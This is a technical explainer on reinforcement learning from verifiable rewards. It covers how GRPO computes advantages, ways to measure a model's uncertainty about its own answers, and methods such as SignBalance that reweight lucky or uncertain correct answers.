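# Using model uncertainty to weight or filter training samples in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

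## What does training on verifiable rewards do with each sampled answer?

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes answers marked right more likely and answers marked wrong less likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check a result. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training a family of open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed checking function.

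The most common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives all accepted answers to a question one weight and all rejected answers another. Some newer methods give some answers more weight than others, or drop them, depending on how uncertain the model was. These methods change a single number in the training update, the advantage.

### From a question to an update

The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over answers to a question. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including the written reasoning, and the rollouts sampled for the same question in one training step form a group. The verifier is the automatic check applied to each rollout. Mroueh (2025) lists the usual kinds in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*: matching the final answer against a known solution, running code against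 unit tests, and testing whether the output follows a formatting rule. In mathematics, the verifier normally checks only the final answer. A reward of 1 therefore shows that the verifier accepted the answer, but the steps before it may still be invalid, as Yu, Li and Wu (2026) stress in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*.

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a rollout gives the probability of the whole text, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. Training acts on this log-probability. For a rollout y to a question x, the policy-gradient update moves the model's parameters in the direction

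A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the policy's probability for the rollout, ∇ log π is the direction that raises its log-probability fastest, and A is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The simplest advantage would be the reward itself, 1 or 0. Subtracting the average reward leaves the expected direction unchanged, reduces the noise, and gives wrong answers a negative push. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate that average. GRPO takes it from the group instead and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

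A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

### The advantage as a function of two counts

With right-or-wrong rewards this expression simplifies a great deal. Let a group contain C correct and W wrong rollouts, and let p = C / (C + W) be its success rate. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct rollout therefore has the advantage (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)), which equals √((1 − p) / p), and a wrong one has −p / √(p(1 − p)). In terms of the counts:

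- correct rollout: A = √(W / C)
- wrong rollout: A = −√(C / W)

Mroueh derived this form for rewards of 1 and 0. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same result for rewards of +1 and −1, because standardising removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

GRPO mostly reinforces the rare success on hard questions and mostly penalises the rare failure on easy ones. In a group of 16 rollouts with one correct, the correct rollout gets an advantage of √15, about 3.87, and each wrong one gets −0.26. With eight correct, each correct rollout gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. With 15 correct, the single wrong rollout gets −3.87.

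The large push applies to the individual rollout, not to the question as a whole. In a group with C correct and W wrong answers, the upward pushes add up to C · √(W / C) = √(CW), and the downward pushes add up to the same amount. Averaged over the group, each total is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct answers. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same factor for a question's expected gradient. The factor is 0.5 for the balanced group of 16 and 0.24 for the group with one success. The hard question therefore gets about half the total push of the balanced one, but all of its upward push goes to a single answer.

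### Why clipping leaves the boost in place

GRPO often takes several update steps on one batch of rollouts, so the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. As a safeguard, GRPO uses clipping, which it inherits from PPO. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and clips that ratio to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a correct rollout has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so the token's gradient is zero.

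Clipping bounds the probability ratio but not the advantage that multiplies it. At the first update the policy has not changed, so every ratio equals 1, clipping has no effect, and the full advantage of 3.87 enters the gradient, as Wang and colleagues point out. In Mroueh's version of the clipped objective, the factor √((1 − p) / p) also multiplies the clipped term. Clipping can limit how much one batch changes the probability of a boosted rollout, but it does not reduce the boost relative to other rollouts.

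Clipping limits probability increases more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with two tokens and an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. DAPO's "clip-higher" method raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8.

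A group with uniform rewards gives no signal. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The all-wrong case is worse because, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the questions just beyond the policy's reach supply no successful reasoning to reinforce.

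Dynamic sampling, another component of *DAPO*, discards these uniform groups and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full. The score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 42 to 50 when *DAPO* added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes. Dynamic sampling filters whole questions and leaves the coefficients inside each surviving group unchanged. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) gives a short proof that all correct rollouts in a group share one coefficient and all wrong ones share another.

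### Four cases, two numbers

The formula depends only on C and W, not on a rollout's wording or the probability that the policy gave it. In *SCARL*, Ke, Zhou and Wu (2026) use a rollout's total log-probability as the policy's confidence in it. They observe that GRPO reinforces a correct rollout that the policy was unlikely to write exactly as much as one it was nearly sure to write, and penalises a high-confidence error no more than a low-confidence one.

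Strictly, only the multiplier is the same. Probability still affects training in two ways. The policy samples its likely answers more often, so they receive more updates. The gradient on a token's raw score is also proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so under the same advantage, the score of a token at 0.99 moves far less than that of a token at 0.10. These effects come from sampling and from the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, and neither involves comparing the policy's confidence with the verdict.

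Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for one question and two of them are correct. One correct rollout and one wrong rollout each have a total log-probability of −20, and the other six each have −60. The advantage is √(6/2) = 1.73 for each correct rollout and −√(2/6) = −0.58 for each wrong one.

| Case | Rollouts | Log-probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1 | −20 | 1.73 |
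| Correct and uncertain | 1 | −60 | 1.73 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | −20 | −0.58 |
| Wrong and uncertain | 5 | −60 | −0.58 |

A gap of 40 in log-probability means that the policy was about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as likely to write the first correct text as the second. Yet even −20 corresponds to a probability of two in a billion. Any particular long text is improbable, so "confident" here means confident relative to the rest of the group. (Length alone also lowers the total, one of several complications in measuring uncertainty.)

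The "correct and uncertain" row is the main source of difficulty because it mixes two kinds of answer that a trainer would want to treat differently. One is the lucky correct answer, whose reasoning does not support its result or would seldom lead to it again. The other is the valid solution that the policy rarely produces. Wang and colleagues write the chance of success as p = r + (1 − r)g, where r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and g is the chance of hitting it some other way. On a four-option question, blind guessing yields four correct rollouts out of 16 on average. A guess and a derivation in the same group then get the same √(W / C), and both can have a log-probability of −60. Raising the weight of uncertain successes therefore also reinforces the guesses, with whatever harm they do, while lowering it also suppresses the valid solutions.

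### Entropy collapse

Ke and colleagues argue that treating confident and tentative answers equally also contributes to entropy collapse, a well-known failure of RLVR in which the policy settles on a few answers and stops exploring. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. At a single token it is −Σ π log π, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and large when many share it. It tends to fall steeply early in training. In the GRPO runs of *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), average entropy began near 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. *DAPO* reports that the answers within some groups had become nearly identical.

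Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall to a covariance. If an update changes the raw score of each candidate token v by Δz(v), then to first order

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

with the covariance taken over the policy's own distribution. Under policy-gradient training, Δz depends on the advantage. Consider two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.33. Raising the score of the likely one by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02, and raising the score of the unlikely one by 0.1 increases it by about as much. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the method in the verl training library, the covariance stays positive through training, which would explain the steady decline.

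The same reasoning applies loosely to whole rollouts. Rewarding the confident success and penalising the uncertain errors sharpen the distribution, while rewarding the uncertain success and penalising the confident error flatten it. In the example group, the sharpening effect is stronger because the covariance between log-probability and advantage across the eight rollouts is about +5.8. Any rule that ties weights to confidence therefore also changes entropy, even if it wasn't designed to.

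Yu and colleagues tested the first-order formula directly on 44 intervals between saved checkpoints from 11 training runs. It gave the right direction of change in 42 of the intervals, and its median relative error was 12.7%. The test used one model family and a single random seed.

It is less clear whether entropy must fall for answers to improve. Cui and colleagues fitted a curve on which performance rises only as entropy falls. But in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, surpassing that of the run without the bonus. This suggests that the loss of entropy isn't necessary. They also found that GRPO raised the policy's probabilities for both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them, which is a problem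 for weighting methods that rely on those probabilities.

### Pass@k

Average accuracy can hide this kind of narrowing, so researchers also report pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the same as average accuracy. If the policy solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% success rate, that chance is 0.02 for one sample but 0.92 for 128. If training raises the success rate on one question from 60% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero, pass@1 rises and pass@128 falls.

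Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k in mathematics because one accepted answer is enough. The same researchers therefore checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each model answered 25 of these questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 and the trained model for 23, so guessing does not explain the base model's coverage of these questions.

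The pass@k curves of a trained model and the model it started from do not always cross at moderate k. Ke and colleagues trained 32 models of up to four billion parameters, some with their weighting rule and some without, and every one beat the model it started from on pass@32. This is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, because 32 is at the low end of the range of k in which they saw the curves cross.

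## How can a model's uncertainty about its own answer be measured?

A training method that weights samples by uncertainty needs a numerical score for it. The scores that take the least compute reuse the token probabilities that the policy produced while generating its answer. Scores that take more compute come from restarting a rollout partway through or comparing several slightly different versions of the model.

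Some scores measure confidence, or how strongly the policy favours an answer, and are usually computed from the policy's own token probabilities. Others measure stability, or how often the policy reaches the same result when it answers again, continues from a partial rollout, or answers under a small disturbance. An answer can be stable even when each response has a very low probability, because the policy may reach the same number through many different wordings.

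### The probability of the sampled text

The summed log-probability of a rollout y with T tokens is

log π(y | x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over t = 1 … T

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. This sum, the confidence score of Ke and colleagues, costs nothing extra because the training step needs the same terms. Its typical error comes from length. No token can add a positive amount, so long rollouts nearly always score lower than short ones.

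Dividing the sum by T gives the mean log-probability. Perplexity is exp(−mean log-probability). It equals 1 when the policy was certain of every token, and 2 when each token was, on average, as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Perplexity and the mean always rank rollouts the same way, but the sum and the mean can disagree:

| | Short rollout | Long rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 1,000 |
| Summed log-probability | −30 | −100 |
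| Mean log-probability | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Perplexity | 1.35 | 1.11 |

The policy was more than 10³⁰ times as likely to write the short rollout as the long one, so it was more confident in the short one as measured by the sum. The mean gives the opposite ranking, because the typical token had a probability of 0.90 in the long rollout and 0.74 in the short one. A rule that boosts uncertain successes would therefore favour the long rollout if it used the sum and the short one if it used the mean.

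Averaging also hides uncertainty at a single decisive step. If the policy chose its method at one token of the long rollout, and that token had a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9, the mean would fall by only 0.003.

Taking the mean does not remove the effect of length either. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) sampled 64 answers per question from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and plotted several scores against response length. Perplexity favoured longer responses, whereas the sum favours shorter ones. Perplexity also gave high confidence to responses that contained no answer, which often resulted from repetition or overlong reasoning. Repetitive text can score as confident because it is easy to predict. In RLVR, the verifier would reject such responses, and they would count as confident errors if perplexity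 were the measure of uncertainty.

### The whole next-token distribution

Token entropy, −Σ π log π averaged over the rollout's positions, uses the probabilities of all candidate tokens, not just the sampled one. If a position has two candidates with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its entropy is the same whichever is sampled. The log-probability of the sampled token is −0.11 for the first candidate and −2.30 for the second, so it mixes the policy's uncertainty with the randomness of sampling.

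The typical error of token entropy is to count differences in wording as uncertainty. If "so", "thus" and "hence" are equally likely, entropy is high at that position even though the choice doesn't affect the mathematics. *SEED-GRPO* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) argues that token entropy therefore overstates uncertainty whenever a policy phrases the same solution in several ways.

Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues propose, measures how far the next-token distribution lies from a uniform one. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p_j, its value at one position is

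−(1/V) Σ log(V · p_j)

and the score for a rollout is the average over positions. A uniform distribution gives zero, and larger values mean more certainty. The formula counts every vocabulary entry equally, so the many nearly impossible tokens matter far more than they do in entropy.

Entropy and self-certainty can rank the same two distributions in opposite orders. For example, over a vocabulary of four tokens, distribution A could be 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and distribution B could be 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001, 0.0001. A has an entropy of 0.17 and B has 0.70, so A is more certain by entropy. But A has a self-certainty of 2.08 and B has 3.57, so B is more certain by that score. B scores higher because it gives two of the tokens much lower probabilities, even though it splits nearly all the remaining probability evenly between the other two.

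In experiments by Kang and colleagues, self-certainty nevertheless did better than the other token scores. It hardly varied with response length, and it was low for responses without an answer. When the researchers used each score to pick one answer from N samples, only self-certainty kept improving accuracy up to N = 64, while the others levelled off or declined after 16. On the MATH test set (competition problems), however, picking the most self-certain of 64 answers gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for a majority vote. Agreement among rollouts was therefore a better guide to correctness than the best token score. These tests also used finished models, whereas RLVR changes the probabilities that the scores depend on.

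*Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2025) computes nearly the same quantity from logits, the raw token scores before softmax. At each position, it takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits and subtracts the average logit. The result equals self-certainty plus the constant log V, and this method avoids taking logarithms of probabilities close to zero.

Xie and colleagues measure uncertainty about individual tokens using the chosen token's raw logit. They argue that softmax probabilities can be poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right. But adding 5 to every logit at a position raises this score by 5 without changing the policy's behaviour, so comparisons between positions can partly reflect an arbitrary offset.

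All of these scores take little extra compute, because the model already computes the full distribution to sample each token. Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty adds almost no overhead.

### The change since a reference model

A rollout can also count as confident because training has made it more likely. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, compare the policy with a reference model, the frozen model from which training started:

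c = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The score c is positive when the policy now gives the rollout more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less. Xu and colleagues apply the score only to wrong answers, and call an error overconfident when c is positive, exploratory when it is near zero, and self-correcting when it is negative.

The score c measures how much training has changed a rollout's log-probability, not how likely the rollout is. If training moves one wrong rollout from −100 to −90 and another from −25 to −28, the shifts are +10 and −3. The first counts as "overconfident" and the second as "self-correcting", even though the first is still far less likely. At the start of training, c is zero for every rollout, however confident the policy is.

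The value of c also depends on length, because it is a sum over tokens. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide it by the number of tokens, which makes it much smaller. They illustrate their method with shifts of 2, 0 and −3. If these were per-token averages, a shift of 2 would mean that the typical token had become 7.4 times as likely, which is impossible for any token that began with a probability above 0.14. Real per-token shifts are therefore probably much closer to zero, and errors probably differ less from one another than the illustration suggests.

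The score requires no extra model passes when the training run already evaluates the reference model, as it does for a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting point. Without that penalty, the reference model has to process every rollout once to compute the score.

### Agreement among final answers

Semantic entropy first sorts a group's answers into clusters with the same meaning and then measures how widely they spread:

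SE = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of cluster k. In mathematics, a program can cluster rollouts by their final answers. SE is zero when all rollouts agree and reaches its maximum of log G when all G rollouts differ, which is 2.08 for eight rollouts. Chen and colleagues use it to decide how strongly a question should affect training.

Suppose that all eight rollouts for a question end in 12, four by factoring an equation, three by the quadratic formula and one by guessing. Clustering them by final answer gives a semantic entropy of 0, clustering by method gives 0.97, and putting each rollout in its own cluster gives 2.08. The value of 0 shows only that the final answers agree. The reasoning can still differ, and 12 can be wrong, because eight rollouts with the same wrong answer would also give 0.

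Semantic entropy is computed per question, so every rollout in the group has the same value. It therefore cannot distinguish a confident success from an uncertain one within the group. A trainer would need something like p_k, the share of rollouts that give the same answer as the rollout being scored, to make that distinction.

A cluster's share can be the fraction of rollouts it contains, or the sum of its rollouts' probabilities, rescaled so that all the shares sum to one. The two methods can give very different entropies. Suppose eight rollouts give eight different answers, two with a log-probability of −20 each and six with −60 each. The entropy is 2.08 by counts but 0.69 by probabilities, because the two likelier rollouts hold practically all the weight. With long texts, the probability-based entropy can depend on only one or two rollouts.

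The sampled estimate in *SEED-GRPO* also differs because it averages −log p_k over the observed clusters without weighting them by size. If seven of eight rollouts agree, the standard entropy formula applied to the cluster counts gives 0.38, while the unweighted average gives 1.11. Results reported as "semantic entropy" in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

When training already samples a group of answers and a program can compare them, measuring uncertainty adds negligible computation. Free-form answers require another model to judge whether each text in a pair implies the other. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so checking both directions takes up to 56 judgements.

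*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that semantic entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are, so a near miss counts as much as a completely different answer. The score also ignores variation within a cluster and does not depend on the rewards. For example, if a group splits evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 whether one answer is correct or both are wrong, but GRPO learns from the group only if one is correct.

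To account for how far apart answers are in meaning, Zhang and colleagues turn them into embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and average the cosine distance between all pairs. A second version clusters the answers first and measures how far each cluster's centre lies from the overall average direction. On two sets of reading-comprehension questions, these distances tracked the variance of the gradient better than entropy did. It is less clear whether they suit mathematics, because two similar-looking numbers can come from very different reasoning.

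### Success after restarting partway

A trainer can also test a rollout by keeping its beginning and letting the policy write the rest again. The continuation score is

s = accepted continuations / all continuations from the same prefix

The prefix is the part the trainer keeps. This score uses the verifier, so it measures how reliably the reasoning so far leads to a correct answer rather than how strongly the policy favours what it wrote. It can therefore help identify correct answers reached by luck.

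Published methods cut the response at different points. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) keeps 90% of the reasoning. *Re²* (2026), which trains models to abandon unpromising attempts, cuts each response at a random point between 0 and 80% and samples several continuations from each prefix. The position of the cut determines what the score s measures. It is the success rate on the question if nothing is kept, and the original reward if everything is kept, including the final answer. A typical error with late cuts is that a lucky answer looks stable because the continuations copied a guess already in the prefix.

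This score takes the most computation of those covered so far. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning* roughly doubles the computation used for rollouts. It only doubles because the continuations are short. Ten continuations, each covering the last tenth of a response, take about as many tokens in total as one full response, and they can run in parallel.

A case from *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which restarts training rollouts from saved prefixes, shows that continuation success and semantic entropy can give conflicting measures of a model's certainty. The question concerned a solid with three holes that cross at its centre. From scratch, six of eight rollouts answered 84 and two gave the correct answer, 72. The trainer then restarted from a successful rollout's prefix, which included a warning not to count the overlap twice. Four of the eight continuations answered 72, three answered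 78 and one answered 84. The success rate rose from 25% to 50%, but semantic entropy also rose from 0.56 to 0.97, indicating greater uncertainty. With only eight continuations, four or more would still succeed about 11% of the time if the true success rate had stayed at 25%.

### Uncertainty that more training would remove

Part of a policy's uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from what the policy has not learned and would disappear with more relevant training. The rest is aleatoric, or randomness that would remain. A single model's probabilities are not enough to distinguish the two. For example, a policy might be split evenly between "so" and "thus", where either word works, or between two theorems, only one of which applies. The entropy at that token is 0.69 nats in both cases, although only the choice of theorem involves something the policy has yet to learn.

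Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, separate the two by comparing several versions of the model. They use low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights on top of a frozen base model. With K adapters, the score at each token is the mutual information

MI = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

where p_k is the next-token distribution under adapter k, p̄ is the average of these distributions and H is entropy. The first term measures total uncertainty. The second is the uncertainty that each adapter has on its own, and subtracting it leaves the disagreement between adapters.

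Suppose there are two adapters and two candidate tokens. If both adapters give 50% to each token, H(p̄) is 0.69, the average individual entropy is also 0.69, and MI is zero. If one adapter gives 99% to the first token and the other gives 99% to the second, p̄ is still 50/50, so H(p̄) is still 0.69. But each adapter's own entropy is only 0.06, so MI is 0.64. Almost all the uncertainty in this second case comes from disagreement between the adapters, which reflects uncertainty about what the model should have learned.

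Adapters agree on most tokens in a rollout, such as brackets and indentation in code. Riaz and colleagues therefore average MI over only the 7% of positions where it is highest. They call this a rough choice, based on earlier work in which 4% to 12% of decoding steps were highly uncertain.

The method takes a lot of computation. Riaz and colleagues train five adapters on an eight-billion-parameter model. The adapters take turns generating rollouts, and all five then score every rollout. This means evaluating each token five times, instead of once as with ordinary confidence, and training the additional adapters.

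The main problem with measuring uncertainty by disagreement between adapters is that the adapters become alike. They learn from the same rollouts, and in pilot runs they converged within two or three passes, after which the disagreement score fell below 0.001. A score near zero could then mean that the model had learned the material or only that the adapters had converged. Riaz and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in their input, which kept disagreement three to four orders of magnitude higher. The score now depends partly on the strength of this penalty, so comparing rollouts within a group is safer than interpreting a score on its own. The adapters also share a base model, so disagreement can be low because they all reproduce the same error from that model.

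Riaz and colleagues tested the score on four open-ended optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a square. In these problems, a better solution earns a higher reward, so the results do not transfer directly to questions with right-or-wrong answers.

### Uncertainty about the reward

The scores above describe the policy and its answers. They don't measure how unreliable the reward may be, which matters most in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where responses are graded by a reward model rather than a fixed check.

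Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of plausible scores for a response instead of one number. They adjust the width of the range on held-out data so that it contains the true score for a chosen fraction of responses, and they use half the width as the measure of uncertainty. A wide range means the reward model has little basis for its grade, however confident the policy is. This method needs one reward model, while an ensemble, the usual alternative, needs several.

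One example has four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8.0. A long one, padded with bold type and buzzwords, gets an unreliable 20.0, which raises the group's mean to 9.0. GRPO then standardises the scores, giving the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The calculation uses only the scores, so an unreliable 20.0 has the same effect as a reliable one.

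Pan and colleagues give uncertain rewards less weight, following the usual statistical practice for noisy measurements. That reasoning does not justify giving less weight to samples where an RLVR policy is uncertain of its answer. If the verifier rightly marks an answer to a mathematics question as correct, the policy's uncertainty does not make the reward noisy, so a low weight needs a different justification.

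Verifiers also make errors, but these are rarely random. An answer-matching program that does not treat 0.5 as equal to 1/2 will reject 0.5 every time. Eight samples that all answer 0.5 will then look the same as a consistently wrong answer, and neither the policy's probabilities nor further sampling will reveal the error.

### What eight or sixteen rollouts can show

Scores that depend on agreement or success also have sampling error, because a group typically contains only eight or sixteen rollouts. More rollouts reduce this error, but they do not make the policy itself less uncertain. If a policy is split evenly between two answers, drawing a thousand samples gives a more precise estimate of the split but does not change it.

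The observed success rate over G independent rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G), where p is the true success rate. At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 for eight rollouts and 0.13 for sixteen, so an observed rate of 4 out of 8 is compatible with true rates from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

Groups with no successes are especially easy to misread. A policy that solves a question 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.66, and sixteen times with probability 0.44. Treating the question as unsolvable would lose the rare valid solutions the policy could have learned from.

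In *Nice Fold or Hero Call*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give up early on hopeless questions and measured how often questions with no success in the first few rollouts had one in later rollouts. They sampled two models on four mathematics and science benchmarks, increasing the rollouts per question from 8 to 16, 24 and 32. Of the questions with no success in the first 8 rollouts, 19.31% had at least one by 16. Of those still without a success, 0.43% had one by 24, and none of the rest had one by 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that 16 rollouts are enough for their purposes to separate hopeless questions from solvable ones, though they acknowledge that very rare successes can still go unseen.

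A measured success rate of zero is unreliable after eight rollouts. Out of 1,000 questions with no success in eight, 193 would gain one by sixteen. Sixteen rollouts appear to be enough on these benchmarks, since only three or four of the remaining 807 questions would gain a success by 24, but this result is harder to generalise. The later gains are about 2% of the earlier ones. Under independent sampling, questions with a success rate p should produce (1 − p)⁸ times as many first successes in rollouts 17 to 24 as in rollouts 9 to 16, so a ratio of 2% corresponds to a p of about 0.4. But a question with that success rate has less than a 2% chance of failing eight times in a row, so few such questions should have been among the original 1,000. Questions with a 5% success rate would keep producing first successes well past sixteen rollouts, so a training set with many of them could need far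 more rollouts than these benchmarks did.

Small groups also bias estimates of semantic entropy downwards, because answers that never appear in the sample add nothing to the estimate. If the policy gives one answer 80% of the time, all eight rollouts agree in about one group in six. The measured entropy is then zero, although the true value is at least 0.50.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed the bias on question-answering tasks in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their count-based entropy estimates from ten samples were lower, on average, than a probability-weighted estimate from 100 samples, which they used as the true value.

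McCabe and colleagues correct for unseen answers with methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The basic estimate of the number of possible answers is k · n / (n − f), where k is the number of distinct answers, n is the number of samples and f is the number of answers that appear exactly once. If eight rollouts give one answer five times and three others once each, the estimate is 4 · 8 / 5 = 6.4 possible answers, compared with the four observed. On biomedical questions with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, their full correction reduced the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 1.68 to 0.80. When every answer is different, the basic formula divides by zero, so they switch to an estimate based on how similar the answers are in meaning.

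## How often is a correct answer lucky, and what does rewarding it teach?

A policy can pass the verifier by luck in three ways. It can guess from a small set of possible answers. It can make an error in its reasoning and still reach the right result. Or it can benefit from chance behavior in the environment or the grader, as when an unreliable tool works on the one call that matters. A valid solution that involves none of these is not lucky, even if the policy rarely produces it.

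All four kinds of success can have the same low probability, so a confidence score does not separate them. The training objective doesn't either. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, the objective depends only on how often the verifier accepts the policy's answers. Each kind of luck needs its own test:

| Kind of luck | What separates it from a rare valid solution |
|---|---|
| Guess from a small answer set | Asking the question without the options |
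| Flawed reasoning | Checking the steps, or restarting the rollout partway |
| Chance in the environment or grader | Repeating the same actions under fresh conditions |

Researchers have used different tests for different kinds of luck, so their percentages are not comparable with one another.

### Guesses from a small answer set

Wang and colleagues' formula for the chance of success, p = r + (1 − r)g, also gives the share of correct answers that come from reasoning, r / p. On a question with four options, blind guessing makes g = 0.25. If the policy reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time (r = 0.1), p is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, and r / p is 0.31. A group of 16 rollouts then has an average of 5.2 correct ones, of which 1.6 come from reasoning.

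The share falls quickly as the question gets harder for the policy:

| Possible answers | Guess rate g | Share reasoned if r = 10% | Share reasoned if r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 31% | 4% |
| Ten options | 10% | 53% | 9% |
| Integers from −10 to 10 | 4.8% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Integers from −100 to 100 | 0.5% | 96% | 67% |

On questions the policy can hardly solve, most correct answers are therefore guesses. GRPO also gives a single correct answer its largest advantage on these questions, unless guessing alone often succeeds.

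Wang and colleagues looked for guessable answers in the MATH training set, which most researchers treat as open-ended. They sorted 7,399 problems by the form of the answer and found that 56% have answers in a form with a limited number of possible values, such as a small integer or a simple fraction. But for all but 46 of these 4,140 problems, a random answer of the right form is correct less than 5% of the time. The rate is 4.8% for integers from −10 to 10, which account for 24% of the whole set, and at most 1% for the other common forms. The average over all 7,399 problems is about 1.5%.

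A policy can do slightly better by favouring common answers. Always answering "2" would score 2.7%. Guessing at random among the ten most common answers would score about 2.1%, because each attempt can use only one of them. Wang and colleagues give the accuracy of this strategy as 20.6%, but that is the share of problems the ten answers cover together. A trained policy can probably beat these rates by choosing a number that fits the question, but nobody has measured how often it does.

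### SignBalance

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance to stop GRPO from boosting lone correct guesses. It gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1 and every wrong rollout −C/W, where C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts in the group. A lone success among 16 rollouts therefore gets an advantage of 1, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. The group's advantages still sum to zero, because the correct rollouts total C and the wrong ones total −C.

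These values are GRPO's advantages multiplied by √(C/W), so SignBalance scales every rollout for a question by the same factor. A correct guess and a correct derivation in the same group still get the same advantage. The advantage of a lone correct answer to a hard question shrinks by about three quarters, whether it was a guess or a rare valid solution. Easy questions gain weight, so when 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, the wrong one gets −15 instead of −3.87.

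Wang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on MATH and tested it on eight benchmarks, four with free-form answers and four with few possible answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, with an average for each group.

| Method | MATH-500 | Free-form tests | Small-answer-set tests | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.6 | 30.0 | 38.5 | 34.2 |
| DAPO | 55.4 | 29.7 | 42.8 | 36.3 |
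| SignBalance | 53.6 | 30.1 | 43.1 | 36.6 |

Nearly all of SignBalance's gain comes from the tests with few possible answers, as the guessing account predicts. Accuracy on MATH-500, the free-form test closest to the training data, fell by 3 points. DAPO came within 0.4 points of SignBalance's average without changing how the advantage depends on C and W. So the gain over GRPO doesn't show that the extra weight on guesses was the cause.

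The margins also depend on few questions. Every reported score on SAT-Math, one of the small-answer-set tests, is a multiple of 1/64. If the test has 64 questions, the rise from 65.6% to 71.9% is four more correct answers. Wang and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on the same eight benchmarks, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. With a three-billion-parameter model, SignBalance raised the average from 42.8 to 43.8, and the MATH-500 score rose slightly instead of falling.

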